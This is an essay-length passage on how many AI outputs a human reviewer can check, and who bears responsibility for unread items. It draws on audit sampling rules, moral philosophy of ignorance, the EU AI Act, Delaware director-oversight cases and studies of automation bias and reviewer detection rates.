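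The 80 percent figure is very permissive for anything that can hurt people. If reviewers accept 57 of 70 sampled outputs, or 81 percent, the true share of acceptable outputs could still be as low as about 72 percent by the same 95 percent standard. An output can be unacceptable without containing a dangerous error, so the figure might be adequate for a tool that sorts survey responses. But a reviewer of medical records could hardly cite it to show that she had followed a sound procedure.

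Yorke also ran an experiment that shows how much results can depend on details a procedure leaves open. She had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, and compared its labels with those of human coders. The eight versions of the instructions and settings she tried had similar accuracy, between 68.2 and 70.3 percent, but 24.3 percent of the questions received different labels depending on the version. A deployer could therefore switch versions without changing the measured error rate, even though the errors would fall on different items, and perhaps on different people.

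She then kept only the questions on which all eight versions agreed. The accuracy of her main version rose from 69.6 to 79.0 percent, although no labels had changed. A deployer that leaves disputed items out of its sample could improve its results in the same way. The audit rules guard against this by giving every item a chance of selection and by counting an item as an error if the auditor cannot check it.

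Another common procedure sends a person only the outputs the AI system seems unsure about. Yorke applied one such rule to all eight versions, flagging every label with a confidence score below 0.99. The rule flagged 0.9 percent of the labels from one version and 41 percent from another. In a queue of 400, a reviewer would check about 4 items at the first rate and 164 at the second. Part of the gap may come from how she extracted the scores, since in some versions the score may not have belonged to the final answer. But a deployer could make the same mistake and still truthfully report that it had followed its published rule.

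### Judging people by everything they checked

Suppose a wrong dose in one of the 330 items outside the sample harms a patient. In a case-by-case assessment, we consider this error alone and ask how easily the reviewer could have found it. In an overall assessment, we ask whether her checking as a whole was good enough. Audit rules are closer to the overall assessment, which Hartford rejects as a way of judging what people ought to know.

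Knowing about many other issues does not make up for harmful ignorance that would have been easy to correct. She considers a comparison with charity, where we do not blame a generous donor for leaving out some good causes, because nobody can give to them all. The cases differ because people usually treat giving as going beyond duty, whereas they have a duty to avoid harming others through ignorance.

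Even for charity, where the money goes matters as well as the total. Hartford imagines someone who gives nothing to famine relief and points to a large donation to the Westminster Dog Show. Judging a person's knowledge fairly would similarly require weighing the importance of what she learned against that of what she neglected, which would itself be very demanding. Requiring people to follow only a few major issues would not help much, because it would excuse someone absorbed in climate justice and animal welfare for ignoring discrimination. Hartford adds that people do not ordinarily judge each other this way, and that it is unclear how anyone would add up everything Samuel knows.

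Random selection from comparable items answers several of these objections. The reviewer doesn't have to weigh unlike items against each other, and an observer can count her checks. Because she doesn't choose which items to check, she can't pick the easy ones. Leaving the patient's record unchecked also doesn't show that she cared less about him, since it had the same chance of being checked as every other record.

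Hartford's point about harm remains. An equal chance of protection is a good answer to the patient only if the deployer could not reasonably have offered him more. If the deployer could have hired another reviewer at little cost, neglecting everyone equally does not justify what happened to him.

Her objection is also strongest when the ignorance was easy to cure, and ignorance of an unopened item is easy to cure only if something singles the item out. Audit rules take account of such signs. The PCAOB requires auditors to stay alert to conditions that may indicate a misstatement, and the IAASB extends this alertness to circumstances that call for work beyond the usual procedures. If a pharmacist phones to query a dose, the reviewer is in the same position as Samuel after the boycott, and has to open that record whether or not it is in her sample.

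Following the procedure does not excuse careless work on the sample itself, such as missing an obvious overdose. The PCAOB treats due care as covering both what an auditor does and how well she does it.

### Rare errors and clustered errors

Random samples are a poor defence against errors that are rare but catastrophic. Suppose that one item in 10,000 contains an error that could kill someone. At 400 items a day, the system makes such an error about every 25 working days, and the reviewer has only a 14 percent chance of finding it. To show that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, she would need to check 37,500 items without finding such an error, which would take more than two years. By then the system would have made about 21 of these errors, and 18 would have gone undetected. Auditors handle this by examining every item where such an error could occur, but that works only if the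 reviewer can recognise those items beforehand. It also leaves her less time for the rest. If she first checks 40 dosing instructions, she has time for 30 of the other 360 items, and even if she finds no errors in them, the upper bound on the error rate for that group is about 12 percent.

Errors can also cluster in one topic, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show. In Yorke's experiment, the model was about 70 percent accurate overall, but on the 60 questions about public lands, 440 of the 480 labels from the eight versions differed from the human coding.

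Suppose all eight of a day's errors are in the ten records from one clinic. The error rate is still 2 percent overall, but 80 percent for that clinic's patients. The reviewer still has a 70 percent chance of finding at least one error, because she selects records at random, but finding one is now more useful. If she then follows the XRB guidance and checks the clinic's remaining records, she finds about 4.6 errors on an average day instead of 1.1. This takes roughly eight extra checks on the days when she finds something, while on the other days all eight errors go out.

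Clusters in time are harder to handle. If the supplier changes the AI model on Thursday, the samples from Monday to Wednesday give little information about Thursday's records, and the reviewer can no longer combine samples from before and after the change into one set of 375. An error that she does not know how to recognise is worse, because no sample size will reveal it. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who confirms the recorded debts that customers owe a company. However many the auditor confirms, she will not discover debts that the company failed to record.

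### Whether to judge the error or the procedure

Audit inspectors judge whether the auditor did the required work, and they do not have to show that the financial statements were wrong. According to the PCAOB (2024), its inspectors found that in about 40 percent of the public-company audits they reviewed in 2022, the auditor had signed an opinion without obtaining enough evidence for it, up from 34 percent in 2021 and 29 percent in 2020. An auditor who skips the work is at fault even if the accounts turn out to be accurate, like Clifford's shipowner whose ship arrives safely.

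Judging reviewers by the procedure is stricter in one respect than judging them by results. If a reviewer approves 400 items unread on a day when none contains an error, she has harmed nobody, and judged case by case on missed errors, she would not be blamed. But if the procedure required her to check a sample of 70, she has failed to do those 70 checks.

The inspection figures are also a reason for caution about relying on published procedures. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the 40 percent figure does not apply to all audits. Still, the auditors were trained professionals who knew that a regulator might examine their files. If nobody inspects the work of people who review AI output, they could easily end up following a sampling rule in name only.

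Supporters of case-by-case assessment can say that the patient needed someone to check his own record, and that a low average error rate does not help him. Small financial misstatements matter to an investor mainly through their total, and an overstatement in one place can offset an understatement in another, but a correct dose for one patient does not offset a wrong dose for the next.

Supporters of the procedure can reply that checking this record would have meant leaving another unchecked. This is a good defence of the reviewer, but the patient may still have a complaint. Even if she did everything the procedure required, it may have protected him too little, because whoever settled on 70 random checks accepted an 86 percent chance that any given error would be missed.

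## Placing the duty on the organisation

Since the deployer sets the reviewer's workload, perhaps it should have the duty she cannot meet. Vanderheiden argues more generally that states and other large organisations have fewer excuses for ignorance than individuals do, because they can process far more information.

Vanderheiden's main example is climate change. An international panel of scientists published its first report in 1990, and some philosophers treat that year as the point after which nobody could plead ignorance of the harm emissions do. Vanderheiden accepts the date for states, which had commissioned the report, employ scientists and can change a whole country's emissions. He thinks it is a mistake to apply the same date to individuals, and admits that he first read one of the panel's reports years later.

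In review work, a deployer can read AI outputs only through the people it employs, so it is no better placed than its reviewer to notice a wrong dose in one of the outputs. But it can see from its own records that a reviewer's queue is too long, and it can hire more reviewers or send her fewer items, which she cannot do. Its greater power to fix the workload is therefore a better reason to hold it responsible than any greater ability to notice errors.

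Vanderheiden also draws on Talbot Page, who wrote in 1986 about firms that sell chemicals of unknown toxicity. Page thought such a firm gambles with other people's health and should pay for any harm it causes, even if it could not have known the danger. A firm that has to pay whether or not it knew gains by finding out early, whereas one that can plead ignorance has a reason to avoid research. Similarly, a deployer that had to pay for every harmful error would want to know its error rate. The rule would make much less sense for an individual reviewer, who would be paying for errors she had no time to look for.

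### When the organisation does not do its part

Hartford considers what happens if institutions neglect duties that people have left to them. In a state that took its moral duties seriously, a citizen might need to do little more than make sure it kept doing so. Hartford thinks most people do not live in such a state. They may have to campaign for their own state to act, and they have to find out about the harm it does in their name, so leaving the duty to the state can increase what they need to know.

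An overloaded reviewer is in a similar position. She still has 400 items in her queue this morning, even if the deployer should have hired five more people. She can refuse to approve what she has not read, report the overload to someone who can reduce it, and record which items she checked.

Refusing protects people from errors best, but 330 items then have to wait, and she may be risking her job. Expecting her to refuse is more reasonable when the unread items are dosing instructions than when they are appointment reminders. Reporting is less demanding. In a useful report, she would state that she can make 70 full checks a day, that 330 items go out unread, and that those items probably contain six or seven errors. She could write it in a few minutes and would need to repeat it only if the figures changed.

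Recording can also be quick, depending on the software. If she had to mark each of the 330 unchecked items, at five seconds each, it would take her 27.5 minutes, enough time for four full checks. If the software treated every item as unchecked until she marked it, she would have only 70 to mark, which would take about six minutes. A doctor or pharmacist who receives an unchecked item can see from the record that they need to be careful with it. Any manager with access to the record would also find it hard to claim they didn't know items were going unchecked.

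These steps demand much less than the campaign Hartford has in mind, because the reviewer deals with one organisation and usually knows which manager sets her workload. But they assume that she can report a problem without being punished.

### The person nearest the accident

When an unread item harms someone, the reviewer's name is on the approval. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system often absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system at that person's expense. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

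One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and water drained away. Backup water could not get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the water level from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

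Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed it mainly to human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but still wrote that the incident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe and told workers to cut corners when testing the valves, and the control room's designers had not given the operators a direct reading of the water level.

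Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Htin writes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She had been streaming a television show at the time of the crash.

The driver's conduct shows why Elish's term should be applied carefully. People near an accident sometimes deserve part of the blame, and calling someone a moral crumple zone means claiming that she got more than her share. Supporting that claim requires working out what each person controlled. A reviewer cannot prevent 330 items from being left over at the end of the day, but she does control whether she approves them as if she had read them.

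### What managers and workers control

de Fine Licht (2026), in *AI Workslop*, sorts out who controls what when AI-generated work looks adequate but lacks the substance the task requires, which is what "workslop" means. Managers set workloads and deadlines, decide what to measure and reward, make the rules for using AI and provide the training. They also decide who has to do the checking and whether those people know enough about the subject to do it. Workers may be able to choose whether to use AI. They have more control over how carefully they check its output, how much repair work they leave for others, whether they disclose that they used AI, and whether they tell anyone that a deadline leaves no time for checking.

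He separates whether a worker acted wrongly from whether she deserves blame. Passing on workslop is wrong if it places a substantial burden on others that would not have arisen anyway and that she could reasonably have prevented. Her own convenience is a weak justification, because harm to others counts for more than an equal benefit to her. If she saves half an hour by sending unchecked text and a colleague then spends an hour correcting it, the time she saved does not justify sending it.

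Passing on workslop can be permissible if the harm is minor or if overload makes it hard to avoid. De Fine Licht thinks it can even be a duty in rare cases, when a rough AI draft is the least harmful way to prevent something as serious as severe burnout. But this holds only if the harm stays among colleagues, who can agree to accept rough drafts from each other. Patients and clients have made no such agreement, so a clinician close to burnout has no duty to let an AI system draft her notes if that would put patients at risk.

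A worker deserves blame only if she also had enough control over her actions and could have known their consequences. Time pressure or an order to use AI may leave her little choice. Without training, she may sincerely believe that a fluent summary is sound.

De Fine Licht lists overload both among the conditions that can make passing on poor work permissible and among the excuses for doing so wrongly. His remarks about patients suggest that which one applies depends on the possible harm. If a reviewer runs out of time and releases an appointment reminder unread, the likely harm is small and she may have done nothing wrong. If she releases a dosing instruction unread for the same reason, the possible harm is too serious for overload to make it permissible, though overload may still excuse her from much of the blame. The hospital has then wronged the patient, even if its reviewer does not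 deserve punishment.

Her excuse also depends on whether she could have reported the problem safely. Saying "I can't check all of this" is one of the few things a reviewer controls, and she loses that option if she expects to be punished for it. De Fine Licht cites a survey of American desk workers in which 52.5 percent said they had sent AI-generated work they considered low-effort, low-quality or unhelpful. People who felt less safe speaking up at work tended to send more of it, although the survey cannot show that one caused the other.

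He concludes that organisations should usually respond by changing workloads, training people and giving them a safe way to report unreasonable demands. Punishment could make workers hide their use of AI, so he would reserve it for high-stakes settings and for people who repeatedly and deliberately leave their work for others to fix. Managers may have excuses too, such as a fixed budget or orders from above, but he finds these less convincing when the problem has long been visible.

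### Requiring what nobody can do

Lawmakers can also create an impossible task. Htin, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, argues that rules requiring human oversight rest on the assumption that a person can watch a mostly reliable system and step in at the moment it fails. If people cannot do this reliably, a regulator that requires it is "effectively mandating a breach of duty". The person assigned to the task then takes the blame for defects in the system.

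Htin applies the Hand formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose that a hospital buys an AI tool because it detects tumours that clinicians cannot see. A clinician cannot verify those findings by eye, so the burden of requiring her to do so approaches infinity. Under a strict application of the formula, she is therefore not negligent for omitting the check. Any breach must lie elsewhere, for example in the hospital's decision to rely on a safeguard that it knew could not work.

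The argument applies slightly differently to a long queue, where the reviewer can do any one of the checks but not all of them. A deployer that requires her to fully check and approve all 400 items has made a breach certain, and it could have worked this out before she started.

Htin proposes three duties in place of a bare requirement to have a human present. Deployers would have to design the reviewer's work around what people can do. In high-stakes work, they would have to add "friction", steps that slow reviewers down and make them think. For example, a judge might have to write down her reasoning before seeing an AI system's risk score. The AI system would have to show when its output was uncertain and which data had influenced it, and reviewers would train on examples of the system's failures.

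Htin proposes that developers should have to show that their systems are robust and that people can oversee them. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer could prove it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Htin argues that one developer can often make a system easier to check for far less than it would cost all its users to check it. But a developer could keep immaculate records of its risk management and still sell a tool that is very hard to check.

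Developers and deployers would both have to monitor the system after its release and report serious failures and near misses to a central database. Once a kind of failure had appeared there often enough, developers could no longer claim that it was unforeseeable. Deployers could use the same reports to warn their reviewers, who would be less likely to be unaware of an error that other hospitals had already found.

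None of these duties limits the reviewer's workload, and adding friction without such a limit can reduce the number of errors caught. Suppose a reviewer must first write down her own reading of the record, which adds two minutes to each six-minute check. She then makes about 52 checks a day instead of 70. Even if she found every error in those items, she would catch 1.05 errors a day, slightly fewer than the 1.12 she catches now. Friction would help if her detection rate started low. If it rose from 40 to 80 percent, for instance, she would catch 0.84 errors a day instead of 0.56. Otherwise, the deployer has to give her fewer items or more time along with the extra step.

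### Who pays and who verifies

Liability rules affect how much checking people do. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a surgeon, who chooses between a safe option and a risky one that may harm somebody else. She can buy a recommendation from an AI system. The system's accuracy is the probability that it bases the recommendation on sound information and is right. The rest of the time it hallucinates, and its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. Before acting, she can pay to verify the recommendation, which exposes only some hallucinations. The developer can spend money to improve the system's accuracy, but the expert cannot observe whether it has done so.

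The table gives the main results for high-risk decisions, in which the risky option would not be worthwhile without further information.

| Who pays for the harm | How much the expert verifies | Whether the developer improves accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The expert | The efficient amount | No |
| The developer, if the expert followed the AI system | Often too little, sometimes too much | Yes, if it expects her to use the system, but by less than would be ideal |
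| The expert, unless she verified | More than is efficient | Only if it expects her to verify |

When the expert pays for errors, she verifies efficiently because she bears all the harm that verification could prevent. But the developer then has no reason to improve its system, since it pays nothing for errors and buyers cannot see the improvement. If the developer pays instead, it has a reason to improve its system, but the expert has less to lose by trusting that system.

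De Chiara and colleagues use example values to show how large the effect can be. The risky option is worth 4 to the expert. In 30 percent of cases it turns out badly, which costs the victim 20 and the expert 4 in lost reputation. Verifying costs 0.2 and exposes 80 percent of hallucinations. With these values, their formulas imply that an expert who pays for the harm verifies a favourable recommendation whenever the system's accuracy is between about 14 and 89 percent. Below that range she chooses the safe option, and above it she trusts the system. If the developer pays, she never verifies, because the possible loss of reputation is too small to worry her.

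An expert who cares more about her reputation may behave less predictably. Since the developer would pay for the harm, she may use a poor system that she would otherwise have ignored, and then verify it more than is worthwhile. Or she may avoid the system altogether because she knows she would not bother to verify it.

Making the expert pay can be the best rule only if it gets her to verify when verifying matters. Once systems are accurate enough, making the developer pay is better, because verification adds little and the developer still has a reason to improve the system. The model also implies that when an expert gets better at spotting hallucinations, the developer may invest less in preventing them.

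These are theoretical results about one expert who makes one decision and is free to verify it. An employed reviewer does not have that freedom for most of a 400-item queue. Making her liable for every error would not give her time to check more than 70 items. The deployer is closer to the expert in the model, because it decides how much checking to pay for. The rule that excuses an expert who verified is also hard to apply, because a court has to find out whether she did. If the court accepted a log of approvals as proof, it would also excuse nominal review.

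### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. Its oversight rules cover only high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These rules would usually not cover a law firm's drafting tool.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article sets a minimum number of checkers only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts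 on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for staffing human oversight. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the provider implements the technical side of oversight and the deployer assigns it to suitable people. Those people must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The deployer must also take measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the provider's instructions.

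Neither article limits how many outputs a person may have to oversee or sets a minimum time for each. "Necessary support" could reasonably include time, and it would be hard to argue that a reviewer with 63 seconds for a six-minute check has the support she needs. But a deployer could point to the third paragraph of Article 26 (activeMind.legal, *Article 26*), which preserves its freedom to organise its own resources and activities when it implements the oversight measures the provider indicated.

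Those measures might still limit the workload indirectly. If a provider stated in its instructions that a proper check takes six minutes, a deployer that allowed 63 seconds could hardly claim to be following them. But neither article requires the provider to specify a time, and a provider selling a labour-saving tool has a reason not to specify one.

These duties do not apply yet. Deployers had expected them in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, 2026) reports that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The amendment kept the staffing requirement, which appears unchanged in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*,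 a copy of the text as it stood on 27 July.

The Commission summarises the articles on its website but warns that the summaries are not legally binding. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, which advises smaller firms, notes that compliance teams often treat an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart can show who the reviewer is, but to judge whether she can do the job, an inspector would also need to know how many items she receives and how long a proper check takes.

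### What directors have to know

American company law has faced a similar question about directors, who cannot watch everything that happens in their company. In the *Caremark* case (1996), shareholders sued a health-care company's directors for failing to prevent illegal payments to doctors for referrals. The company had paid about $250 million after an investigation into the payments. The court in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, approved a modest settlement because it thought the claims were weak. It also said that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a reasonable system for bringing important information to them.

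Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its reports. Shareholders rarely win such cases because they must show bad faith, not just carelessness. But in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court let a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the shareholders, the board had no food-safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety, and warnings that reached managers did not reach the directors.

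A deployer could adopt the same arrangement for review. Its directors need regular figures on how many items arrive, how many get a full check, how many errors the reviewers find and how many items go out unread, but they do not have to read the items themselves. The reviewer's daily record would supply most of these figures. If the figures showed 330 unread items a day and the directors did nothing, they could not claim they had not been told.

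The patient could not sue the directors under *Caremark*, because they owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. Directors who looked at the figures, discussed them and decided in good faith to accept 330 unread items might not have breached it. The duty helps ensure that a warning reaches someone with the power to act, but unlike Naito's cap on reviewers' hours, it does not limit their workload.

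### Whether anyone would still be checking

A critic could object that moving the duty from the reviewer to the organisation leaves nobody checking. The reviewer would say the deployer set the volume, the deployer would say it had assigned a reviewer, and both might blame the developer. The economic model partly supports this objection, because in the model an expert who can pass the cost of errors to the developer often stops verifying.

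The deployer should have a duty of its own, in addition to the reviewer's. The reviewer still has to check 70 items carefully, and she cannot use the number of items to excuse a careless check. A manager at the deployer has to decide what happens to the other 330 and sign the decision. That manager can hold the items back, assign more reviewers, or release them with a notice that nobody has checked them. Every item then has a named person responsible for it, and nobody has to claim to have read something they have not.

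Under this arrangement, the manager would be responsible for most of the errors that get through, because nearly all of them are in the unread items. Reassigning responsibility does not find any errors, so patients are no safer until the manager does something about the volume. But the manager has the power to do that, unlike a reviewer who takes the blame for every error.

The manager's review could also become nominal, with 330 items released every evening without any thought. Reporting the figures to the directors makes this easier to notice. Releasing items this way is also less misleading than a reviewer's false approval, provided that the notice stays on each item. Where approval implies that someone has read the item, as with a patient's record, the manager has to keep back any item that hasn't been read.

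Placing the duty on the organisation requires an organisation of more than one person. A lawyer who practises alone deploys the AI, manages the work and reviews the output herself. She has nobody to report an overload to, but she can use less AI-drafted material.

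## How many errors reviewers catch as volume grows

All of these limits depend on what share of the errors a reviewer finds in the time she has. The 80 percent used in the example for a six-minute check is an assumption. In real and simulated reviews, researchers have measured shares from about 25 percent to nearly 90 percent, and the choice between the limits can depend on where in that range a reviewer falls.

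### A minute for everything or six minutes for some

The reviewer does not have to pick 70 items. She could divide her 420 minutes equally among all 400 and skim each one for 63 seconds. If eight items contain errors, 70 full checks of random items find 1.12 of them on average. Skimming finds 8s, where s is the detection rate of a skim, so it finds more errors if 8s > 1.12, or

s > 0.14.

This is also the chance that 70 full checks, chosen at random, find any given error. A skim that caught a quarter of the errors would find two a day, nearly twice as many as the full checks.

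Whether a skim catches 14 percent of errors depends on how quickly the reviewer can notice them. Suppose she finds the same share of the remaining errors in each second of checking. If she finds 80 percent in six minutes, she will have found about 25 percent after 63 seconds, well above 14 percent. But to find a wrong dose, she must first open the patient's record and look up the prescription. If that takes the first 32 seconds of every check, the skim catches only 14 percent and loses its advantage. If it takes more than a minute, she will catch only errors she can see in the draft itself, such as an impossible dose.

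Skimming also makes it harder to estimate the AI system's error rate. If a reviewer finds two errors in 400 skimmed items, and her skim might catch from 10 to 40 percent of errors, the error rate could be from about 1.25 to 5 percent, even before allowing for chance.

### Detection rates in medical review

According to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, primary care physicians typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, or 36 seconds each. AI tools now draft replies to such messages. In 2025, Biro and colleagues planted mistakes in some drafts to test how well physicians check them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors and omissions.

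If a 63-second skim did that well, the reviewer would find between 2 and 2.7 of the day's eight errors. But the result also gives reason to doubt the assumption that a full check catches 80 percent of errors. If a full check caught only a third, 70 full checks would find fewer than half an error a day, and skimming would find more with a detection rate of only 6 percent.

Reviewers of notes produced by speech recognition did far better. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. These errors were common, and misheard words often make a sentence look odd, whereas a fluent AI-written reply reads normally even when it is wrong. The paper also notes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the clinician has to notice that something is missing. In simulations,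 clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note.

Doctors' accounts of their own checking are less informative because doctors can report only the errors they noticed, so their answers do not give a detection rate. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners and found that 44 percent of the 141 who used AI note-taking tools reported errors in 10 to 30 percent of the notes. Forty-one percent said they corrected nearly all their notes, and 16 percent said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Frequent editing does not give a detection rate either. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI-drafted replies and edited nearly all of those before sending them. This suggests they were not approving drafts unread, but someone can shorten a reply or soften its tone without checking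 the facts.

### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is one reason a reviewer may miss an error she has time to find. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had an automated aid that usually announced when a gauge needed attention. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students missed it 41 percent of the time, although the gauges showed it plainly. Students without the aid missed 3 percent of the same events.

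Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent. The researchers had written the suggestions and no patient was at risk, so the effect may be smaller in a clinic.

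Automation bias varies between groups. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, when both received advice from an AI decision aid. The rate of automation bias was 9.0 percent among the public and 3.9 percent among the cadets. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. A reviewer with that tendency would delay many good items, and the detection rate does not measure those delays.

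Incentives may explain part of the variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the task and gained by finishing quickly. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that resembled their own work. An overloaded reviewer has expertise and a stake in the result, but she has a reason to hurry, as the online participants did.

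Evidence from actual care is more reassuring. In a randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's report on the patient with notes by physicians who had not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the physicians were not copying the chatbot. The comparison does not show how many of the chatbot's mistakes they would have caught.

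### The three-hundredth item of the day

People also become less attentive when they watch for something that rarely happens. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. In his clock test, which he published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer that moved one step every second, and reported the rare occasions when it jumped two steps. They missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

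A reviewer reads and decides on each item, which may keep her more alert than watching a pointer, but she usually has other work too. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded from studies in aviation, medicine and the military that automation bias depends largely on how people divide their attention. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people are especially likely to skip an independent check under heavy mental load. As volume grows, reviewers can therefore catch a smaller share of errors even in items that get their full six minutes.

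It is uncertain how much reviewers' attention declines over a day of checking output from current AI systems. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment read only 50 mammograms, so it provides little evidence about the last hours of a day with 400 items. If attention does decline, a deployer could rotate reviewers or give them breaks to keep the detection rate from falling. Putting the items in random order would at least keep the same kinds from always coming last.

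### Errors that seldom occur

The rarer an error is, the more often people overlook it when it appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The searchers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect in a reanalysis of an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and harmless ones. The students practised first and knew what share of each set was cancerous. When the share was 10 percent, they missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous cells on average. Many of the images are hard to classify, and someone who knows that cancer is rare has reason to call a doubtful cell harmless. The effect is probably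 smaller for a reviewer who compares a dose with a record, because the two numbers either match or do not, but she may still stop looking sooner if she has found no errors all morning.

Reviewers' lower detection rate when errors are rare also offsets part of the benefit of a better AI system. Suppose a system improves so that 0.5 percent of items contain errors instead of 2 percent, but a full check catches only 50 percent of them instead of 80 because the reviewer so seldom finds any. The share of checked items that still contain an error then falls from 0.4 to 0.25 percent. That is a drop of about 38 percent, compared with a 75 percent drop in the system's own error rate.

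A majority vote does not solve the problem. If each of three people classifies a cancerous cell correctly with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. At p = 48.9 percent, the vote is right 48.4 percent of the time. Epping and colleagues found that adding votes increased the number of misses when 10 percent of cells were cancerous. Holding an item back whenever any one reviewer objects would work better. Two people who each caught 49 percent of errors independently would together catch 74 percent, though they would also hold back more correct items, and people often overlook the same errors.

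Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests. Cancerous cells made up 20 percent of the new images. The researchers mixed in images with known answers, gave participants feedback on those, and varied how many of them were cancerous. Participants missed fewer of the cancerous cells among the new images when half of the feedback images were cancerous than when a fifth were. A deployer might therefore raise the detection rate by showing reviewers more errors, without giving them more time.

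### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The best evidence on time per item comes from American patent examiners. When the Patent Office promotes examiners, it expects them to finish each application faster. Between the lowest and highest grades in the study, the time allowed falls from 45.1 to 23.4 hours for applications about artificial intelligence and from 19.7 to 10.2 hours for those about simple tools. An examiner who cannot state a reason to reject an application must grant the patent.

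In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) studied 1.4 million applications handled by about 9,000 examiners. They compared each examiner before and after promotion, so differences in strictness between examiners do not alone explain the results. Supervisors assign applications within a technical unit more or less at random, so promoted examiners are unlikely to have simply received better ones.

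As the allowance fell by about half, the share of applications that examiners granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the statistical method. Overall, they granted 68 percent. The grant rate jumped at promotions but did not keep climbing between them, and at the highest grade it fell slightly over the following years, so the jumps are hard to attribute to experience. Two of the later promotions also let examiners sign off some or all of their decisions without a colleague's approval, but grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which did not give examiners that authority.

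Other changes in the examiners' work fit the same explanation. With less time, they searched less for earlier inventions themselves and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner has to combine several earlier documents. Owners were generally less likely to renew the additional patents, and later patents cited them less.

Frakes and Wasserman had no list of wrong decisions, so they could not calculate a detection rate. They inferred that some of the additional patents were invalid by assuming that examiners decide correctly, on average, when they have enough time. But examiners with more time might also find bad reasons to reject good applications. The study also predates AI-drafted applications, and we cannot infer the effect of having one minute rather than six from a comparison of 10 and 20 hours. Still, it shows that trained reviewers, doing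 their ordinary jobs, looked less carefully and approved more when they had less time.

### One company doubles its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence of what people do when AI tools increase the volume of work to review. It analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it into the product. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests completed per engineer within a year.

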